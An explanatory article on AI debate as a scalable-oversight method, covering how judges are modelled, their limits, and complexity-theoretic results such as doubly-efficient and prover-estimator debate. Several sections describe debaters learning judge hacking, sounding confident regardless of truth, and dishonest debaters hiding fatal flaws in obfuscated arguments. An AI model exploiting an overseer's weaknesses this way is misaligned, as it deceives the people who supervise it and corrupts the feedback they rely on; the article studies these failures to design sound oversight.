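# How AI debate protocols model a human judge with limited knowledge

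## What does the judge do in an AI debate, and in what ways is the judge limited?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give AI systems reliable feedback when the people giving it know less than the systems do. Every debate design assumes that the judge could not settle the question alone, and makes further assumptions about what the judge can and cannot do.

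### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater receives a reward that depends only on the verdict. The game is zero-sum: if the judge picks the first debater with probability *p*, the second wins with probability 1 − *p*, so neither can gain except at the other's expense.

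The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A sensible judge might change sides after every statement, so the debate ends when one debater resigns, believing that nothing more it could add would change the judge's mind. The judge's own feeling of certainty doesn't end the debate, because a judge who felt certain of Bali after Bob's first answer would not have considered the passport.

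The debaters never list everything that bears on the choice, because the possible arguments and counterarguments form a tree far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through that tree. If both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals plays better by watching one game between them. Because the debate follows only one path, a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through loses, even if Hawaii is a good destination, and a debater can win by refuting a single one of the opponent's points.

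### What the verdict is for

Debaters are rewarded only through the judge's verdict. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), they therefore have no motive to be truthful apart from the judge's decisions, and they may learn either to help the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If a judge tends to side with whoever sounds more confident, training will produce debaters who sound confident whether or not they are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the current term, judge hacking, for learning to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of by being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training models with feedback from other AI models, treats judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training with present models and protocols,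 unless designers restrict what the debaters can do.

That concern applies most directly when debate is used to train a system, which was its original purpose. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI post that announced the proposal, describes debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals. The debates serve as practice, so once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. Because people are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the practice debates.

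The other use is a single consultation, in which someone with a question reads a debate about it and acts on the result. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe debate in roughly this way, as help for a human judge who must select a good answer. Later work separates the two uses more carefully. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a judge better reward labels for training, and distinguishes this from helping a person find an answer. Michael (2024) makes the same distinction in the conference talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying that it is progress if debate makes a supervisor more accurate, but that the aim is to train a model to be truthful.

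In a single consultation, a mistaken verdict produces one wrong answer, but in training it does more harm because it teaches the debaters a move they will use again. The two uses can even call for different verdicts on the same transcript. Suppose Bob catches Alice in a false claim about flights to Alaska, but neither has made much of a case for either place. The traveller has learned little about where to go, but a trainer still has good reason to give Bob the win, to discourage false claims. Irving and colleagues propose telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even when the result leaves the original question open.

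### Five kinds of limit

Papers on debate often call the judge "weaker" or "limited" without saying how. Even careful lists can combine different limits. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes bias, missing domain knowledge and limited cognitive capacity among the reasons people answer badly, but mentions lack of time only as something that makes limited cognitive capacity worse. To tell such limits apart, it helps to ask what a particular judge would need to reach the right verdict.

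Sometimes the judge only lacks a fact that someone else could supply, as when a house buyer doesn't know that the cellar floods every winter. Experimenters can create this limit easily. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the debaters read a short story but showed the judge only their arguments and the brief passages they chose to quote. The interface highlighted those quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Some guarantee of this sort is essential, since, as Irving and colleagues observe, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

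A judge may have every fact and too little time. Picture a parent who has fifteen minutes over lunch to choose between two forty-page insurance policies. Both documents are on the table, and by evening the parent could work out which is better. Michael and colleagues wrote this kind of pressure into the judge's score:

S = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who ends at 50 percent scores −1 before the penalty, and one who ends at 80 percent scores about −0.32. Each further round subtracts 0.05 from the score, so continuing raises the expected score only if the judge expects to learn more than 0.05 bits. A judge who is already about 99.4 percent sure cannot expect to learn that much from another round, however informative it is.

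A human judge can also lack computing power, meaning the amount of reasoning a person can carry out and keep in mind. A driver looking for the shortest route through forty deliveries has the same limit. The driver knows all the addresses and distances, but the number of possible orders has 48 digits, so even a free weekend would not help. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can follow any three neighbouring statements in a hundred-statement debate but never the whole. For experiments, they propose using a judge who knows less than the debaters instead of one who reasons less well, because debaters who could outthink people were hard to find in 2018. This substitution is convenient but somewhat risky, because a judge who lacks a fact only needs to be shown it, while a judge who lacks computing power may see the entire reasoning and still be unable to check it.

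A judge can also make mistakes even with all the relevant material at hand. A teacher who marks a favourite pupil's essays too kindly is biased, while one who gives the same essay a B on Monday and a C on Friday is noisy. Marking the essay several times and averaging the results removes most of the noise but none of the bias. This difference matters when theorists try to account for judge error in their proofs. Irving and colleagues worry most about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. True statements can also bias a judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. For example, "nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" describe the same operation.

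The last limit is the judge's motives, which can lead them to give a verdict they don't believe. For example, a manager on a hiring panel may see which candidate is stronger but vote for the other because the stronger one might take the manager's job in a few years. More information, time or training in logic would not change that vote, but incentives might. The scoring rule above is partly an attempt to provide them, since a judge gets the best average score over many debates by reporting honest beliefs. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges on a leaderboard by that average, but paid everyone by the hour regardless of score.

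Michael distinguishes between what a person wants, what the person asks for, and what an overseer rewards. An overseer acting in good faith, who carefully checks that a system followed its instructions, can still reward the wrong behaviour if the instructions didn't capture what the person wanted. The basic instruction to the judge also depends on goals, since whether a true statement counts as "useful" depends on what somebody is trying to do.

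### The judge and the judge model

The real judge is the person or AI system that reads the transcript. The judge model is the description of that judge that a protocol or proof relies on, and it can differ a good deal from the real judge. Part of a judge model usually prescribes how the judge should behave. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines debate protocols as rules of the game that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should evaluate their arguments. People may not evaluate arguments that way in practice.

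In their theory of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and from this they derive how hard a question debate could settle in principle. This limits H's computing power but leaves out human limitations such as favouritism, bad days and worry about one's job. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the theory treats judges as "limited but free of error". In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that was given only a few pixels of each picture. OpenAI described such classifiers as models that "metaphorically represent humans" and wanted to replace them eventually with human judges or models trained on human judgements.

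A real judge can depart from the model. Under the rules, refuting one point is enough to win. Suppose Bob makes two points, one emotionally powerful and the other dull, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading. Alice should win, but Irving and colleagues expect that a human judge may be tempted to keep believing the powerful point, and they suggest explicit instructions against this.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a broader problem with current oversight protocols, which break a hard task into smaller ones and assume that a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each. Some of the smaller tasks will still be hard. For example, human experts may disagree about how much one experiment should count when deciding whether an AI system is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own aims. The paper argues that breaking up the task still helps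 as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it leaves open how far this holds for AI safety research.

### What to compare a debate with

To tell whether a debate helped, researchers need to know how the judge would have done without it. One baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the possible answers and chooses without help from any AI system. Carro and colleagues explain that this baseline is useful because a judge who answers correctly after a debate may already have known the answer. In their own experiments, they instead ask each judge for an opinion before the debate begins, which gives a baseline for that same judge.

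In consultancy, a single AI system or human expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this condition, assigning the consultant the correct answer half of the time and doubling the length limits so that the judge received as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a language model on people's ratings of its outputs. In that training, too, one person evaluates a single expert that may be unreliable, and if raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful.

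Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) observes that consultancy can induce automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's advice too readily. A debate could beat consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than with direct answering, so a study needs to compare debate with both.

Variants of consultancy isolate particular features of debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) defines double consultancy, in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant responds to the other. If judges do better with debate than with double consultancy, the gain comes from refutation and not merely from hearing both sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where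 the debaters are large language models, includes an interactive debate in which the judge can also ask for clarification after each round, as the judge of a consultancy can.

### Why a lie might lose

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep the lie consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They illustrate this with a photograph that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle around the animal's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, has to explain the green some other way, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob must then invent another explanation, and the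 dispute narrows to one pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

They say the claim must be established empirically for each setting. If it holds, they hope that honesty will be the stable result of training. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone, both would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

The claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is at least as much about judges as about debaters. Alice's answer defeats Bob only if the judge knows what grass looks like, sees why the missing green matters and is willing to give up a first impression. Irving and colleagues add "given a human judge" when they restate the assumption later in their paper. For Michael and colleagues, the claim means that the most successful strategies lead judges to good, informed decisions, rather than tricking them, confusing them or prolonging the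 debate indefinitely. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

The judge may fail to recognize a flaw in a debater's argument. Alice might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and Bob's rebuttal might need a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A judge with the wrong goals might see the flaw and not care. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. Debate could produce unbiased answers if a biased judge is willing to adjust once someone points the bias out, but it could produce answers worse than the judge's own if the judge is happy to hear the bias confirmed. The paper suggests, only as an intuition, that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it. It allows that this threshold may vary so widely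 between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them.

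## What can a judge decide with little time and computation?

In the first theory of debate, the judge is H, the error-free algorithm that Irving and colleagues put in place of the human. H must run in polynomial time, which means its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. This excludes procedures that take 2ⁿ steps, which quickly become impractical. For an input of 100 symbols, a procedure that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer.

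PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can erase and reuse its memory, so a small memory allows a very long computation. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits runs through about 10³⁰ values before it repeats. Working out perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves is a PSPACE problem, because an algorithm can examine one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next.

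### From checking an answer to judging a debate

Without help, H can answer only the questions in P. If an AI system can give H evidence, H can also answer questions in the class NP, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku grid. Irving and colleagues compare this level to ordinary training on human ratings, where people can't produce the answer but can recognise a good one.

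An opponent extends the judge's reach further. Suppose Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and H then decides. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when

there exists an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas cover all of PSPACE. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already supplies most of it: for any PSPACE problem, one can write such an alternating formula with a polynomial-time H at the end. Alice chooses at every "there exists", Bob chooses at every "for every", and the formula becomes a debate. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

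Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small case, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her claim, so she says that four lie below 8 and three lie from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he points to it. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the upper range again, and Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob points to 14–15, and Alice has to name a number. She names 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5. The judge has done three small additions and tested one number. For primes below 2²⁰⁰, the debate would need about 200 splits instead of four, but the judge would still test only one number.

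The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could point to the right half only because he knew the true count in each half, and for numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 10³⁰ steps. The second is that the judge answers the leaf question correctly. A judge who thought 15 was prime would have declared Alice the winner and accepted her false count for the whole range. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They use the results to suggest that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the method.

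### Honest debaters with limited computing power

A training method that rewards honesty only in debaters with unlimited computing power is of little practical use. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore requires that the honest debater be able to win with little more work than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's side must also be efficient, which is why the method is called "doubly-efficient debate".

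Irving and colleagues treated the human judge as an algorithm that somebody could in principle write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead divide the judge into a verifier, which mechanically applies the rules of the debate, and a human oracle, which the verifier consults when the rules require an opinion. The oracle receives a question, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous, and returns an answer in one step, and nobody can inspect how it reached that answer.

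This change explains why the method needs two debaters. Complexity theorists showed decades earlier that a polynomial-time verifier asking random questions can check any PSPACE computation with help from a single untrusted prover. Their methods rely on an exact mathematical description of the computation, which doesn't exist for a human opinion about a clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorems fail once the computation includes calls to a black box. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again.

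Their simplest protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out her whole computation, including the answer she expects from a human wherever the task calls for human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads only those lines and checks that step, consulting a human if the step is a matter of judgement.

This check of a single computation step is the basic form of cross-examination. Debaters can also use cross-examination to question an earlier copy of their opponent. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps. The number of human judgements stays constant, so the human makes no more of them for a thousand-page contract than for a ten-page one. This works only if both debaters can predict human answers accurately, because Alice has to write them down and Bob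 has to spot the wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that AI systems may not be that accurate.

People also disagree with each other. To allow for this, the protocol can treat the oracle as picking a person at random and reporting that person's answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice claims that a human would call a given study flawed with probability ¾, rather than that the study is flawed. If Bob objects, a group of human raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾.

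Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long computation, so the proof requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to them. If every oracle probability shifts by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K times that amount. The average of a thousand yes-or-no opinions easily meets this condition, but whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because one changed opinion reverses the result. The number of human judgements grows with K², but for a fixed K it again doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

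A constant number of samples can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, a single disputed step requires about 20 million samples of human judgement. The theorem only requires this number to stay fixed as T grows, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The result therefore describes how the amount of human judgement scales, but gives little indication of how much one debate would require.

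### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write everything out. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this may be impossible because the version of a computation that a human could judge can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own version is short. In that case, debaters have to go back to splitting a claim into parts and examining only one of them, as in the prime-counting game.

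In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this approach, which they had found by running debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They offered no fix and suggested that it may limit both debate and related methods that break questions into parts.

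The standard illustration again involves primes. Let x be the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. Alice claims that x is prime. To support this, she divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows that at least one is false because a quick test called Miller–Rabin shows that x is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time, which is what the RSA cipher depends on, so Bob has to guess. Alice divides the range he picks into ten smaller ranges, and after about 300 rounds they reach a single number. The judge divides x by it, finds a remainder, and correctly reports that it is not a factor, so Alice wins.

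The judge answered the easy leaf question correctly, but the verdict was wrong because Bob had led the judge to the wrong leaf. An unlimited Bob would have factored x, so this problem doesn't arise in the PSPACE theorem, which assumes unlimited debaters. With realistic debaters, a reliable judge isn't enough, because a debater must also be able to find the leaf where a correct answer would lead to the right verdict.

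If each claim has q parts and the debate lasts d rounds, Bob will reach a single hidden flaw by random guessing only about once in q^d debates. That is too rare for him to learn from in training.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob, the estimator, express a reasonable degree of doubt instead of having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his doubt is misplaced.

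1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims jointly, so he can express the belief that exactly one of ten is false without knowing which.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate moves to that subclaim and returns to step 2.
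5. When the subclaims are small enough, a human judges the one that remains, and the rules compare Bob's last probability with the human's answer.

Alice earns a reward in each round if Bob's probability for a claim is inconsistent with his probabilities for its parts and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. A larger error earns her a larger reward. If she gets the direction wrong, she receives a penalty.

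In the factoring example, Bob says that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and gives each range a 90 percent chance of being empty. Alice picks a range and says that his 90 percent is too low. She is probably right, since nine of the ten ranges are empty, but Bob is off by only 0.1, so she gains little. If she does the same within that range, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice can't do better without knowing where the factor is. Bob now wins when there is a flaw that nobody can find, whereas Alice won such debates under the older rules.

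The same rule is a problem for an honest Alice. If x really is prime and she offers the same ten-range argument, Bob can respond with the same probabilities, and nothing in the debate distinguishes her true argument from the false one. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that still hold when one part fails, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

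Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If eight of twelve studies were favourable, overturning two of the eight leaves six against six, and the claim is false. If someone picks those two at random, each favourable study has a ¼ chance of being overturned, but the claim is certain to fail, so ρ = 4. A proof with twelve essential steps has ρ = 12, because a 1-in-12 chance of error at each step can be enough to guarantee an error somewhere.

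The reward for an honest prover shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level of the debate, so this difference compounds. Over three levels, training would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to get a useful signal from arguments like the drug claim, and 12³ = 1,728 for arguments like the proof. The ten-range argument about x, with ρ = 10 and 300 levels, would need on the order of 10³⁰⁰ debates, which is too many to run. But Alice needs only one stable argument, and for a prime x she could present a primality test instead of a search for factors.

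If no stable argument exists, the protocol errs toward caution, and a truthful prover loses. Soundness, the guarantee that a dishonest prover can't gain on average, holds with or without stability. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might submit the mathematical parts of an argument to proof-checking software and save prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors found and corrected it.

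The soundness result has three practical limitations. First, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For twelve subclaims that factor is about 69 billion, so the claim that Bob needs only a little more computation than Alice depends on keeping q very small. Second, the proof shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists. The procedure that constructs one needs the true answers, which nobody has, so ordinary training would have to find it some other way. Third, the guarantee applies to rewards averaged over many questions, so a judge could still reach the wrong verdict in any particular debate.

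### How many bits must the judge read?

Unlike these results, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact measure of the judge's own workload, called debate query complexity, or DQC. For a function f that maps a string of n bits to a yes or a no, DQC(f) is the smallest number of bits that a verifier needs to read, from the input and the debate transcript together, for the honest debater to always be able to force the right verdict. The verifier may choose each bit based on the bits already read. The transcript can be any length, because DQC counts only the bits that the verifier reads.

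The main upper bound uses circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one according to a fixed rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". If some circuit with s gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The proof again uses cross-examination. Suppose a circuit has 1,024 gates, and Alice claims it outputs 0 while Bob claims it outputs 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, which takes 1,024 bits. Bob writes the address of one gate whose value he says is wrong, which takes 10 bits because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. The verifier reads the address, then the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 10 + 3 = 13 bits. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he points to the final gate and Alice has written a 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

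The debater who is right can always win this game. If the true output is 0, Alice can fill in every gate correctly and leave Bob no error to point to. If the true output is 1 and Alice writes 0, at least one gate must be wrong, because the output would be correct if every gate followed from its inputs. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to the address. A circuit of about a million gates needs 23 bits.

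For some circuits, the judge can read even less. The debaters can start at the output and take turns choosing which input of the current gate to follow, until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge then reads one bit for each level, plus the input bit. A circuit that combines 1,024 inputs in pairs has ten levels, so 11 bits are enough.

There is also a minimum number of bits the verifier must read. If it reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those it has already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could read across all possible runs. If f depends on all n bits of its input, those positions must include every input bit. Otherwise, changing a bit the verifier can never read could change the right answer without changing the verdict. So ℓ must be at least log₂(n), or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the verifier make random choices and err up to a third of the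 time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

The central theorem is that the functions whose DQC grows no faster than a constant times log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory if it also receives a hint of polynomial length, the same hint for all inputs of a given size. One half of the proof starts from the old PSPACE debates, in which the judge runs a polynomial-time computation at the end. Here Alice writes out that computation instead, and Bob challenges one step. The number of bits the judge must read is logarithmic in the length of the computation, which is at most a constant times log n. For the other half, a judge that reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many positions, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything it might do and serve as the hint.

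The number of queries the judge needs is tiny, but it depends on the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". Their bounds don't quite support this, because 20 is the lower bound for an input of that size. If the judge's final computation in the original debate needs a circuit of n³ gates, the upper bound is 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 bits, and the theorem doesn't fix the exponent.

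Proving that a debate needs more than the floor would be hard. By the upper bound, a proof that an explicit problem in P has a DQC of at least log₂(n) + 6 would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best such lower bound so far is about 5n gates, and improving it is a famous open problem.

### From bits to people

The title of the 2026 paper refers to efficiency "with your time", but its theorems count bits. A quick judgement requires a small number of queries, but a small number doesn't guarantee one, because some queries take much longer than others. A single query might be reading the value of a gate, which a person can check at a glance, or asking the human oracle whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, which could take an expert an afternoon. The count also leaves out the time it takes to understand what a query refers to. A ten-bit address is useful to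 a circuit checker that already has the wiring diagram, but someone sent to line 4,000 of an unfamiliar legal argument may have to read much of the rest to understand that line.

The proofs also assume that the judge reads every bit correctly. Suppose the judge in the 1,024-gate example misreads each bit with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 13 right is 0.99¹³, or about 88 percent. Errors in the address are especially harmful. If Bob has found the one faulty gate and the judge misreads a digit of its address, the judge will probably inspect a correct gate and rule for Alice. Repeating the check would remove most of these errors but would require more reading, and it would not help with an oracle that is consistently wrong about a certain kind of question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human oracles and debaters with limited computing power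 among their open problems, so it isn't yet known whether the logarithmic bound holds in the conditions that doubly-efficient debate was designed for.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start from the person instead. They study a single language model defending a claim to a human reviewer, an arrangement closer to consultancy than to debate. In the debate proofs, as they note, human answers define what is correct and an algorithm does the verifying. In their model, the human does the verifying and may get it wrong. The guarantee therefore needs two numbers for every check: q, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person performs the check correctly, and c, the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

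1 − c(1 − q)

The requirement on c has to hold at every point in the conversation and against every possible answer from the model, including a truthful answer laid out to make the check harder. An average success rate across many reviewers would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues expect c to rise with effort and expertise and to fall as the reviewer has to keep more material in mind. They cap the number of rounds to allow for fatigue.

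Their running example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a proposed schedule has any clashes. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If only one requirement fails, a correctly performed check misses it 99 times in 100, so q = 0.99. With c = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent, but has time for only 20. More time wouldn't solve the problem, because a good schedule has to pass all of those checks too. If every slip by the organiser might lead to a rejection, its guaranteed chance of approval is practically zero.

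If an opposing debater, Bob, knew the schedule, he would name the clash, using seven bits for the address, and the organiser would only have to compare two entries. The theory of debate describes this saving, which depends on Bob being able to find the clash. The saving does not improve c, so an organiser who misjudges one comparison in ten could still give the wrong verdict in one debate out of ten.

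Dividing the work into smaller checks helps only if each one becomes easy enough. Zhang and colleagues compare one complete check of a matrix multiplication with five small random checks that take the same total effort. Under their assumptions about mental load, the complete check could miss a wrong result 6.2 percent of the time, and the five small checks 3.3 percent. If the complete check is only half as taxing as they assumed, its error rate falls to 3.4 percent and the advantage of the small checks nearly disappears. These loads are illustrative, and the paper's simulations used language models in both roles, so the paper does not measure c for a human reviewer.

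## Which models of the judge's beliefs and goals are used?

The theorems about circuits and queries describe what a judge can compute, and Zhang and colleagues add the chance that a person performs a check correctly. A fuller description would also cover what the judge believes before the debate, how much each argument changes that belief, and what the judge wants. Kovařík and Carey model the judge as an ideal reasoner who updates probabilities. Researchers studying AI feedback or persuasion have instead modelled people who misread what they see, or who care about some arguments more than others.

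### A judge who updates by Bayes' rule

Kovařík and Carey define debate as a game about a world that the judge cannot fully observe. The setting consists of the possible worlds and their probabilities, a question, the available answers, a measure of how far each answer is from the truth, and the experiments the judge can run. The designer chooses the rules of argument and the rewards. The game is much like the one Irving and colleagues described, except that a world is first drawn at random and shown to both debaters, they choose their answers simultaneously, and the judge runs one experiment after the arguments end. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher reward.

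The debate error is the distance between the outcome and the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if optimal play by both debaters leads to zero error in every world that could occur.

Most of Kovařík and Carey's results concern a simple version called feature debate. A world is a list of features with values between 0 and 1, like the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the question is what value some function f of those features takes. Each argument reveals one feature. The judge can verify any single feature, so lying about one would hurt a debater once the opponent pointed it out. Kovařík and Carey therefore consider only true statements, so a debater can mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal.

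The judge starts with a prior belief that matches how often each world really occurs. After each debater has revealed N features, the judge's patience runs out. The judge then averages f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighting each world by its probability. If f̂ is that average and the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second debater's reward is −u₁. A debater gains by giving an answer that is closer to the judge's final estimate than the opponent's answer.

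Suppose the answer depends on three features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each debater can reveal one feature. Alice claims that all three are 1, and Bob denies it. The judge initially gives Alice's claim a probability of 12.5 percent. If any of the three is 0, Bob reveals it, the probability drops to zero, and he wins with the right answer. If all three are 1, Alice can reveal only one, which raises the probability to 25 percent. Bob can keep it there by revealing an irrelevant fourth feature, and even if he reveals one of the other two, it rises only to 50 percent. Bob can therefore win with the wrong answer, because one feature can be enough to refute Alice's claim but all three are needed to prove it.

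If the question is instead whether the number of 1s is odd, the judge stays at 50 percent whichever two features the debaters reveal, because the last feature is equally likely to make the total odd or even. When the total is odd, and Alice says so by answering 1 while Bob answers ½, she loses, with a reward of −½ to his ½. Both debaters see all three features and know the right answer, but the best strategy for each is to answer "50 percent".

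More turns solve both problems. If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the true answer wins. The three-feature questions would require three turns per debater. Kovařík and Carey also show that no better general guarantee is possible. With N + 1 relevant features, a debate about whether all of them are 1 can end in the largest possible error, and a debate about whether their total is odd has an average error of ½.

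A judge who updates perfectly can also swing between opposite opinions while being confident in each. Suppose each of the three features has only a 10 percent chance of being 1, but all three are 1. The judge starts with a 24 percent probability that the number of 1s is odd. This rises to 82 percent when a debater reveals the first 1, falls to 10 percent after the second, and reaches 100 percent after the third. At each step the judge expects no more 1s, which is reasonable given the prior. If the debate stops after two reveals, the judge is 90 percent sure that the number is even, which is false.

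The last speaker has an advantage in such a debate. If each debater has one turn and irrelevant features are available to reveal, optimal play leaves the estimate at 24 percent when the debater arguing for "odd" speaks first and at 82 percent when that debater speaks last. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably far from truth-promoting if reversing the order of speaking changes the rewards a great deal. But a debate can also fail to promote truth when the order makes no difference. When the three features are fair, the estimate is 50 percent in either order, and the error is still ½.

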